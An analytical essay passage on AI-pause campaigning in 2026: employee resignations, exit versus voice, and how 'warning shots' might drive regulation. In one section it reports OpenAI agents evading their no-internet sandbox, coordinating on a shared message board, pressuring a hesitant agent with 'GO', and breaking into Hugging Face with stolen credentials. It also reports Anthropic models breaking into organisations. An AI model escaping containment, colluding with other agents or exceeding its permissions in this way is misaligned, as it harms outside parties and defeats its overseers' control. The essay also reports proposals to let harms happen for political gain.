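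PauseAI also had a practical reason for the break, since outsiders confused the two groups. A reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* had already warned PauseAI that each group's conduct would affect the other's reputation. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought PauseAI approved of Elmore's methods. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the group's name, though he did not endorse all of PauseAI's reasons for the break. Some commenters suspected that PauseAI mainly wanted to reassure funders whom PauseAI US had angered.

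### The dispute over trials

Elmore's comparison of AI developers to the defendants at Nuremberg started a long argument. One commenter saw it as a call for state violence. Another replied that societies hold trials so that people don't resort to violence, and that a court might already be able to convict someone of reckless endangerment for building a machine that they believe could kill everyone. The second commenter also thought OpenAI should face criminal liability for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and promised to accept whatever the courts decided.

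Critics answered that "Nuremberg" suggests executions, since the tribunal sentenced 12 people to death, and retroactive criminal laws, which the US Constitution forbids.

A more practical objection is that attacking companies can leave their employees no way out, which Sun Tzu and the economist Thomas Schelling both warned against doing to an opponent. A researcher who expects to go on trial if the campaign wins has a strong reason to work against it and little reason to give it evidence. PauseAI can use that evidence, because a paper by a company's own safety staff may persuade a politician more than anything a volunteer says.

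One commenter proposes forgiving almost all AI development up to September 2026 and strictly enforcing new laws from then on. Staff could then avoid punishment by stopping this work. Developers could do the same under Alex Sobel's bill if its new crimes apply only to future conduct, as new crimes normally do.

### What each side assumes about staff

PauseAI assumes that many AI company employees share its fears and feel trapped in a race. It has some first-hand knowledge of them, because it says its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers are engineers who left the industry after they realised how dangerous AI was becoming. If many others are close to leaving, insults could push them back towards their employers.

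Elmore assumes that friendly treatment helps keep AI company employees in their jobs. She aimed *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* at people who think AI companies have at least a one in ten chance of killing everyone, but who stay on good terms with the companies' employees or work there.

In an online discussion in 2025, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote that a worldwide halt lasting decades would be much better than the present course, and was about 70% confident of this. The employee stayed because they wanted Anthropic to have more influence than its rivals, but would probably quit if large numbers of people at other companies felt the same way. These views make the employee a promising recruit for PauseAI. But the employee also said that expressing them inside Anthropic did little harm to their standing, so the company's tolerance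 of dissent may be part of why they stay and keep building models.

Others don't share the fear. An OpenAI employee in the same discussion thought superintelligence had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades, and felt good about speeding up the technology. Someone with that view sees no reason to feel guilty, so a campaigner would have to argue about the risk before sympathy or shame could have any effect.

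### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choices these employees have in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Complaints carry more weight if the organisation believes the people complaining might leave.

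An employee worried about AI can keep quiet, object internally, object in public while keeping the job, leave quietly, or leave and explain why. The last option is called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a post on the website of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, explains it as the idea that anyone who thinks their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave immediately and warn governments and the media.

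The post responds to Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI risk. He favours a global pause but opposes making SURA the main strategy, because he wants a fallback if no pause happens. In the fallback, the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make powerful AI safer, and release it just before less careful rivals overtake them. This plan requires people worried about AI risk to work at the careful companies.

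*Contra Scott on SURA* objects that every company in the race can tell itself that it is the good one. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the burden of proof on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone, though he thinks he and Alexander differ less in practice than it appears.

A company can also stop work on capabilities without losing its staff. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that moves these staff to alignment and products, then restarts the work if no rival follows. Some campaigners, including Stop the AI Race, prefer to ask each company to promise to pause if the others do. Irving doubts that such a promise is always easier to get than a unilateral pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do.

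### What one resignation changes

Critics of SURA often say that the company will simply hire someone else. Suppose it has 2,000 researchers who contribute equally, and its progress is proportional to their total output. One resigns, the job stays empty for three months, and the replacement is 90% as good. In the first year the company loses

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325

of one researcher's annual output. Divided among 2,000 researchers, that sets its work back by about 1.4 hours. Each later year costs it another 26 minutes.

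If the resignation makes news, it may also make legislation more likely or lead colleagues to leave. A researcher who stays may instead persuade the company to be more careful. The table compares these effects using invented probabilities.

| Event | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| One quiet resignation, over the first year | 1.4 hours at one company |
| News that leads 20 colleagues to resign in the same way | 28 further hours at that company |
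| News that raises the chance of a law halting frontier training for a year by 0.1 percentage points | 8.8 hours at every company the law covers |
| Staying, with a 1% chance of persuading the company to wait a month | 7.3 hours at one company |

Resigning quietly achieves almost nothing here, unless the researcher is one of the few the company can't replace. Resigning publicly does more good than resigning quietly, even if it raises the chance of a year-long halt by only one in 6,000. The choice between resigning publicly and staying is much closer. A senior researcher whom executives trust might have more than a 1% chance of persuading them, while a junior one might have none.

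The 90% figure also covers only skill. If the departing researcher worked on safety, a slightly worse replacement makes the company slightly less safe without slowing it down. A replacement who takes the job knowing why it is vacant will probably be less inclined to object than the person who left.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They used what Hirschman called "voice", appealing publicly for change without threatening to leave their companies.

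In the 2025 discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for every company to shut down, including their own. The letter's 1,100 signatories asked for the means to slow down, which is much easier for an employee to support, so the letter doesn't contradict his prediction. But the number of signatories is far above the 12 respected employees that one of his opponents had predicted could, by speaking openly, change what their colleagues felt able to say.

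The clearest sign of the letter's influence is that Dario Amodei borrowed wording from it for his own call in September. The letter may also have reassured executives that they could back a slowdown without losing their staff. It had less visible effect on the government it was addressed to.

### Coxon, Robinson and Bengio

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years there, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity to leave. That financial sacrifice makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, as critics often do with warnings from AI companies.

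Coxon's resignation directly prompted two people to respond. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR. Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Coxon's resignation made him want to explain his own departure sooner than he had planned.

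The wider surge of attention had several causes. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) lists other news from the same few days. Anthropic disclosed that Iran had used its model to target American warships and that the Houthis had tried to use it to build ballistic missiles, and the public learned of another cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI agents. Amodei published his call for a slowdown that Saturday in response to the whole crisis, and nobody outside Anthropic can say whether he would have written the same essay if Coxon had stayed.

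The campaigns benefited quickly, most visibly from a rush of sign-ups to PauseAI UK. Fournes urged everyone working in AI safety to drop what they were doing and contact journalists and politicians. Coxon could explain in a sentence what took the summer's technical reports on rogue agents several pages, and he had given something up to say it. He probably did more to get people who were already alarmed to act than to alarm new people.

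David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is a weaker case. Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports. By early October he had quit, calling its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls, and in November it described new requirements, including written safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. But Axios had reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the company had started this work before Robinson's departure became public.

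Yoshua Bengio tried to turn these individual departures into a trend with his appeal of 8 October, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He makes an argument close to Elmore's in a manner like PauseAI's. He writes that he is not judging those who stay, who have more information and resources than the public, and admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He then says that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that anyone who puts safety first should leave.

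Bengio also offers them somewhere to go. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just promised it more than $200 million. He therefore gains if people accept his advice, but the offer also makes the advice easier to accept, because a researcher who can continue similar work elsewhere gives up less than one who has to leave the field. There is no public count of how many people left because of his appeal. Some who agreed with it may have waited for Anthropic's share offering the following month, or decided to stay because they could finally sell their shares.

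### If only the unworried stay

Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would have complained the loudest if they had stayed. His best-known example is a public school whose most demanding parents move their children to private schools, so the public school faces less pressure to improve. Similarly, if everyone who fears AI resigns from AI companies, only people who don't fear it will decide whether to release a dangerous model.

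Departures from OpenAI provide some evidence for this. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, and the company broke up their team within days. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left in 2020, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety, and founded Anthropic. This was worse from the campaigners' point of view because it added another fast competitor to the race. Bengio reduces that risk by sending people to a non-profit.

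The evidence from September 2026 is more favourable to exit. Coxon's departure seems to have made it easier for people to speak out, at least for a while, since Hubinger agreed with him in public and kept his job. It helped that Anthropic still employed someone senior who was willing to agree, and after many more departures there might be nobody left who would.

People who stay can also lose their influence without noticing. Hirschman drew on the experience of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and did not resign. One of them, James Thomson, wrote in 1968 that the government had tamed its dissenters by giving them a recognised role. President Johnson would greet his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The dissenters felt they had done their duty, and their colleagues could show they had heard the other side. Hirschman saw that someone who stays to prevent something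 worse can justify staying indefinitely, because that reason grows stronger as the organisation deteriorates.

Similarly, Coxon told TIME, in an interview that Bengio quotes, that his colleagues at Anthropic had accepted that the race would go on and thought the best they could do was to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. People who think this way aren't speaking up much inside their company, so it would lose little caution if they left.

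Worried employees can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as a particular broken safety promise or the release of a model that had failed a test. Several employees who made the same commitment together would be harder to replace or ignore. The Anthropic employee who would quit if enough people at rival companies felt the same way needs to find out how many do, and campaigners could try to provide a way.

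### What companies gain from friendly critics

Elmore's side fears that worried employees make a company look responsible. A lawmaker who hears safety researchers talk calmly about their work may conclude that the experts have the problem under control, especially if the researchers never say they would prefer everyone to stop.

The Google DeepMind researcher's description of company rules gives this worry some support. He said large companies let employees speak to journalists or appear on podcasts if they trust them not to produce alarming headlines, and that press offices often ask for the right to edit a podcast. An employee who ignored the rules would lose this permission, and one who kept ignoring them might lose their job. He considered this normal professional behaviour, and thought people should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't speaking their whole mind. But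 he regretted that some of his own listeners might draw the wrong conclusions.

His critic in that discussion found the arrangement misleading, because companies use alignment research to justify work that many of the researchers consider reckless. Several elected officials had told him they noticed that company staff never asked governments to shut down all the AI companies. This complicates ControlAI's briefings, because a lawmaker can reasonably ask why the people who best understand the danger still work at these companies if it is so great.

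None of this shows that PauseAI's courtesy helps the companies. They gain credibility mainly by employing worried researchers and showing them to the public, and they would keep doing this whether or not volunteers were polite. Campaigners would help the companies more by praising their safety work or appearing beside their executives. PauseAI can be friendly to individuals and still ask them, every time, to say publicly what they say in private.

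There is little evidence that the friendly approach changes minds either. The former engineers in PauseAI say they left the industry because of the direction AI was taking, and it is unclear whether meeting campaigners influenced them. Coxon and Benton both blamed competition between the companies for the neglect of safety. To learn which approach works, campaigners could ask people who have left what influenced them, but no group seems to have published such a survey.

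### Google's staff and Project Maven

The best-known employee revolt over AI took place at Google in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying that the company should not be "in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. Two months after the letter became public, Google said it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

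These employees had several advantages over worried staff at an AI company today. They wanted Google to give up one contract, which was worth very little to a company that took in more than $130 billion that year. Skilled AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. The employees also used voice and exit together. Thousands of signatures showed how many people agreed, and a few resignations showed that some felt strongly enough to leave.

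Their success did not stop the project. Other contractors took over the work, and in 2024 the data company Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Google's restraint didn't last either. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

Employees at a frontier AI company are more likely to win narrow demands than to get it to stop training stronger models, since that is its main business and its rivals would continue. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped them and told former employees they could keep their equity. The change cost OpenAI almost nothing, and people who leave can now say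 why without risking most of their savings.

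## Preparing for warning shots

Many campaigners expect governments to act only after something goes wrong. They use "warning shot" to mean an AI incident short of catastrophe that could persuade people to act. One of PauseAI UK's scenarios for success begins with a serious but survivable disaster. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause, including the capacity to turn such an event into political action. Campaigns can't choose when an incident happens, so their work is to have proposals, people and explanations ready beforehand.

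### How a policy window opens

The standard account of why timing matters comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who held 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others about American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, people decide that something needs attention because of statistics, complaints or a crisis. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and revise them for years. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A major change becomes possible during a policy window, a short period when someone can join a recognised problem to a ready proposal while the politics are favourable.

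An AI accident would mainly affect the problem stream. Campaigners would still need a draft law and legislators willing to vote for it.

Thomas Birkland studied accidents and disasters of this kind, which he called focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal that worse harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the aftermath depended heavily on who was already organised. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for better preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is one of the clearest examples of such an event leading to legislation. Congress had argued about liability for oil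 spills for some 14 years, and passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the accident.

The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gives other American examples. Congress built the 2008 bank rescue largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, it passed a cyberattack reporting law that drew on recommendations a federal commission had published nine months before the hack became public. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. People inside government or close to it wrote all three, which is discouraging for a group that works mainly through protests. The PATRIOT Act also shows that a ready proposal can pass whether or not it is a good one.

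PauseAI draws on a related idea, the "moment of the whirlwind", from Mark and Paul Engler's *This Is an Uprising* (2016). In such a moment, a single event brings a surge of people into a movement, far beyond its usual membership, and things that seemed politically impossible become achievable for a while. Da Rui and Fournes think only a movement that already exists can use such a moment.

Two American reactor accidents fit this view. Few people noticed when part of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted in 1966. After a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, at least 65,000 people marched in Washington within six weeks. By then the country had an anti-nuclear movement and a critical press. But Three Mile Island was also more frightening at the time, since the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident,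 had opened 12 days earlier.

### Getting ready

Campaigners have already drafted two texts that a minister who wanted to act the week after an accident could start from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets out a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI and keep current, safe applications available. The other text is ControlAI's British bill.

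Campaigners also need experts whom journalists trust and can reach within hours, because early coverage affects whom people blame. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Shanto Iyengar found that viewers of news reports about single cases tended to blame the individuals involved, while reports about a general trend led viewers to blame society or government. A company can blame an AI accident on one faulty model. Campaigners will want to explain it as a consequence of how all the companies build AI, and they need volunteers already organized to take that explanation to politicians while the story is still news.

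Campaigners' explanation of a warning shot works better if people have heard it beforehand. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 10% chance that AI companies can't control their strongest systems, and then a company's agents break out of a test. She should raise her estimate to 18% if she considers a break-out twice as likely when companies lack control as when they have it, and to 53% if she considers it ten times as likely. A company that calls the break-out an ordinary bug is trying to persuade her that it is about equally likely in both cases. Campaigners can establish in advance that it is much more likely when companies lack control, by telling her which events to expect if they are right.

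*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests asking officials to agree beforehand which events would count as a tipping point, so that it is harder for them to explain those events away. *Explaining the Joke*, a post from within PauseAI, compares the group's early advocacy to carving out a riverbed before a flood.

### When to raise the alarm

PauseAI has a procedure for mobilising its supporters called the Warning Shot Protocol. According to an invitation by the organiser Lowry, PauseAI first used it in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. In *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, PauseAI warned that Mythos might be "the last warning shot we get before an actual catastrophe".

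The alarm was reasonable, since national security officials shared it. In June President Trump ordered the government to strengthen its networks against AI-powered attacks, and his administration briefly restricted Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable. But another warning shot, rather than a catastrophe, followed three months after PauseAI's warning. Supporters who remember the word "last" in that warning may respond more slowly to the next call.

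False alarms can be harmful. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes and found that more people died where a larger share of forecasters' warnings had been false, probably because residents had learned to ignore them. Political supporters can likewise lose trust in a campaign that raises false alarms.

The best rule for when a campaign should mobilise depends on how quickly false alarms drive supporters away. Suppose 12 alarming incidents happen in a year, and only one of them can open a policy window. A campaign that mobilises for all 12 is certain to include that one, but it loses some of its remaining supporters after each false alarm. A more selective campaign mobilises for three incidents and has an 80% chance of including the one that matters. The table shows the share of its original supporters that each campaign can expect to mobilise for that incident,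 counting a missed window as zero.

| Supporters lost per false alarm | Mobilising for all 12 | Mobilising for three |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 65% |
| 2% | 90% | 78% |

Mobilising supporters after every incident is the better rule only if they forgive false alarms easily. A campaign could also issue a press statement and brief lawmakers after a minor incident, and call for mass action only when an event meets conditions it has published in advance. It might require that an AI system acted without instructions, that the harm reached outsiders, and that someone other than the campaign confirmed both.

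### Eight criteria for a warning shot that works

In 2026 several writers who support MIRI's call for a halt published a framework on the forum LessWrong for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. Seven of their eight criteria concern the event itself. The eighth is whether a well-formed policy response is available, with advocates able to promote it. They left the eighth criterion out when they judged particular scenarios, because it depends mostly on how well people have prepared.

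| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | Military use | Cyberattack on vital services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely: it could plausibly happen | Yes | Yes, and much of it already has | Yes |
| Timely: governments can still act afterwards | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral: people feel the impact | Yes | Yes for armed robots, no for secret command systems | Yes |
| Sudden: it happens over a short time | Yes | Mostly no | Uncertain |
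| Unexpected: it changes what people believe | Yes | Only if new systems easily beat the old | Doubtful |
| Attributed: people see AI as the cause | Probably not | Uncertain | Fairly likely |
| Backlash: people turn against AI development | Weak | Very weak | Weak |

A pandemic would be frightening enough to serve as a warning shot, but it would be hard to link to AI. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and proving that an attacker had used AI would be harder still. The evidence might be in chat records that an AI company may have deleted or prefer to hide. A careful attacker could split the work between several accounts and models. Governments fighting the disease would be using AI to develop treatments, and might conclude that they needed more of it. A severe pandemic could also leave them too busy to regulate companies that were still improving their models.

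Armies are adopting AI gradually and mostly out of sight. Robots are more visible, but people have had time to get used to them. Ukrainian forces captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines, and the press covered it as defence industry news. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, so people who watched them fight might ask their own government to buy some. If police used armed robots against a crowd, many people would blame the police or the manufacturer.

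For cyberattacks, the framework compares two earlier cases. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The company shut down its pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-east. The second attack was less sophisticated, but it interrupted ordinary life. An AI-driven attack of that kind would get attention, but AI companies would answer that defenders need better AI too.

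The paper concludes that no warning shot may well produce an adequate response. Backlash is the weakest criterion in every column. But in all these scenarios people use AI as a tool, so the obvious remedy is to stop those people or defend against them. The framework leaves AI systems that escape human control for later study. An AI system that acts against its own developer's wishes raises more direct doubts about the developer.

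### The break-in at Hugging Face

That happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the agents, the running copies of its models, were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Since May, some had been using a shared software service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. When agents got stuck on test problems, many of which no OpenAI model had solved, they searched outside for the answers and shared what they found. They then used stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws to break into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data.

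METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most already had the answers they needed but kept going because they believed the test would also check how they had found them. It did not, so the attack did not improve their scores. One agent hesitated to harm a real company's systems without permission until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

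Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, and disclosed two days later that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using the message board and the internet.

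The incident meets several of the eight criteria well. Attribution was very clear, because OpenAI confirmed that no human had directed the attack. The news was sudden, it contradicted people who had treated loss of control as science fiction, and it came while governments still had time to act. But few people felt its effects. Nobody died, no service that the public relies on stopped working, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face.

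*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) collected conflicting reactions the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called for people to take loss of control seriously. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions, because the leading American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack and they had turned to a Chinese one. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted American policy to support open models that could compete with China's, while Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models. Other specialists recommended stronger containment or better online credentials. Only some of these lessons support slower development, and a lawmaker could accept most of the others without limiting what companies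 train.

### What the incident changed

OpenAI paused some aspects of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed other training runs and tightened its security. It paused a second time after a research model gained limited internet access, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Both times, a single company stopped to repair its containment and then resumed, which falls far short of the pause PauseAI wants.

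Within days of the incident, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill in Congress on shutting down dangerous AI systems, as Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported. Congressional bills usually take longer to write, so the sponsors had probably drafted most of it beforehand, as Kingdon would expect. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* also lists the Frontier Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would let the government suspend work on models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Greg Casar called the break-in "extremely alarming" and demanded compulsory testing and disclosure of incidents. Two months later, he and Bernie Sanders presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

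Congress had not passed a law in this window by early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer reported that the three major proposals were still pending and that Trahan's revised version of the Frontier Act set no binding federal safety standards. The courts may act sooner. California is suing OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May should help the state argue this.

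Public opinion seems to have moved very little. A survey published in June found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same share that AP-NORC found in late September. The surveys may have worded the question differently, but a large shift would probably still have shown. The incident could still have made people care more about a view they already held.

The day after the disclosure, Connor Leahy, ControlAI's American director, told Fortune that people he had spoken to in Washington were "freaking out quite a bit". Ten days after the disclosure, about 40 organisations sent Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), the largest joint response to the clearest warning shot so far. The letter asked for an investigation and for lawmakers to consider stronger safeguards, but it did not request a pause, so its demands were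 much milder than the campaigns' own. The Future of Life Institute signed it, along with many climate and consumer groups, but PauseAI and ControlAI were not among the signatories.

The campaigns probably influenced how people understood the incident more than how they responded to it. AI safety researchers and campaigners had spent years explaining what a warning shot would be, and within a day experts were calling this incident one. OpenAI adopted the term in August. But OpenAI had its own reasons to pause after losing control of its agents, and American officials were already worried about Mythos. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thought the incident might not bring regulation by itself but added to a series of wake-up moments.

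PauseAI UK's rush of sign-ups came only in September. If this was a moment of the whirlwind, it arrived several weeks after the main accident and followed Jacob Coxon's resignation more closely.

### Hoping for a disaster

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has long objected to people in AI safety who say they hope for a warning shot. She finds it callous to hope for the kind of disaster they are trying to prevent. She also thinks they misunderstand how people learn from such disasters. In her example, an AI system that runs hospital equipment decides that intensive care patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut and another a software update. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have stopped following the story, and some of those still following it have started a debate about end-of-life care.

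Elmore thinks a warning shot works only on people who already know what the event would mean, can recognise it quickly and have some idea of what to do next. Her own warning shot was the release of ChatGPT. She already knew the arguments about whether a machine could ever use language like a person, so the release persuaded her that AI smarter than humans would arrive in her lifetime. She left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months. She concludes that campaigners should do the same work whether or not they expect an accident. That seems right for most of what they do, though a campaign that expects an opportunity after an accident also has reason to keep draft laws and some money in reserve.

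Yudkowsky and Soares are as doubtful in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any survivable accident to come from a fairly weak system, because a superintelligence that turned against people would not leave them time to respond. Companies could then blame the accident on the system's stupidity and offer a smarter one as the remedy. They point out that the world did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after people suspected that a laboratory leak had caused COVID-19. But they also argue that a prepared group can use a loosely related event. After September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks to justify an invasion, although the attackers had been based mainly in Afghanistan. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could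 use a minor AI disaster in a similar way.

*Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also raises the concern that people who get their news from different sources may no longer agree on what has happened.

A blog post from August 2026 argues, more hopefully, that governments may act without a disaster. Politicians could wait for other kinds of accident before acting because their own lives were rarely at stake, but a single AI catastrophe could kill them too. The post compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because those governments responded by racing to build the bomb. The argument also depends on leaders believing that AI could kill them.

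The evidence is better for another part of the argument, that people mostly need to pay attention and that a harmless event can make them do so. Coxon's resignation hurt nobody and brought in more supporters than the break-in appears to have.

*Go Mobilize* cites as a precedent the European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, which succeeded without any clear accident involving the crops. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. But in 1996, after years of official reassurance, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. Europeans had just learned to distrust such assurances, so a shock in a related field may have helped the protests succeed.

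### Whether to let accidents happen

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggest that preventing small accidents could make a ban on dangerous AI research less likely. People seldom support banning something they have not seen do harm, so engineers who prevent every visible failure might keep the public complacent until a failure that nobody survives. In *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), Sterri and Skjelbred interpret this to mean that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

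Simple arithmetic can make this look attractive. Suppose safety engineers could prevent an accident that would kill 1,000 people. If letting it happen raised the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and a ban lowered the chance of extinction by ten points, the expected number of lives saved would be

0.01 × 0.10 × 8 billion = 8 million.

Nobody knows whether a given accident would make a ban more likely. According to the LessWrong framework, a pandemic might persuade governments that they need more AI. If an accident that kills 1,000 people is just as likely to lower the chance of a ban by a percentage point as to raise it by one, the deaths bring no expected benefit.

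Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the likelihood of serious harm for a distant goal that may be unreachable or unnecessary. They also think the plan would probably fail, because companies would describe a small accident as a technical fault and a very large one might come too late. A mid-sized accident may never happen, since a dangerous system could behave well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to.

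These objections don't apply to a campaign that tries to prevent accidents and speaks about them when they happen anyway. Such a campaign will also be more believable, because people will not listen to a warning from someone who chose not to prevent the accident.

Campaigners can also get much of the evidence without the harm by demanding that companies disclose their near misses. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, in cases going back to April. A disclosure law like the one Casar wants would reveal more such cases while engineers continued to prevent worse ones.

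### Using unrest over automation

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses instead. If AI replaces workers quickly in many countries, they expect unions, small businesses and others who fear for their income to demand that governments halt AI development at its current level. A ban that workers wanted to protect their income would also protect everyone from extinction. Job losses are harder to dismiss as a technical fault than an accident is, and unions have more members and better international links than AI safety groups.

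The change has to be fast. When automation is gradual, displaced workers find other jobs, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and people blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might temporarily support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI or universal basic income.

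They admit that this is "ethically dubious", but consider it more acceptable than exploiting accidents, which they place closer to terrorism. Most people allow companies to replace workers with machines with proper notice, partly because automation has made nearly everyone richer in the long run. That justification fits the campaigners' plan badly, because they would want the harm to workers for the anger it causes and would then try to stop the technology that was supposed to make people richer.

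Mass unemployment could also make a catastrophe more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that some unemployed experts would help terrorists misuse AI, that angry voters would choose authoritarian leaders who refuse to cooperate with other countries, and that unstable governments would be more likely to go to war. But they argue that slowing automation would not be safer, because a ban on using AI at work would leave companies free to keep developing it, and lifting the ban later would release much stronger systems all at once.

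Dangerous AI might also arrive before mass unemployment does. Sterri and Skjelbred expect investors to demand profitable products at each stage, which would spread AI through the economy before the most dangerous models exist. Later events give reason to doubt this. Anthropic completed its record share offering without mass unemployment, and AI companies already use their models to speed up the research that produces stronger ones. Workers increasingly fear losing their jobs to technology, but this falls far short of an international uprising.

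The plan would also need two groups of campaigners, one to speed up automation and another to befriend the workers who suffered from it. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the plan could be self-defeating if the public found out. The proposal is already published, and a union leader who read it would have little reason to trust allies who had worked to put her members out of a job.

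## Getting from national politics to an international treaty

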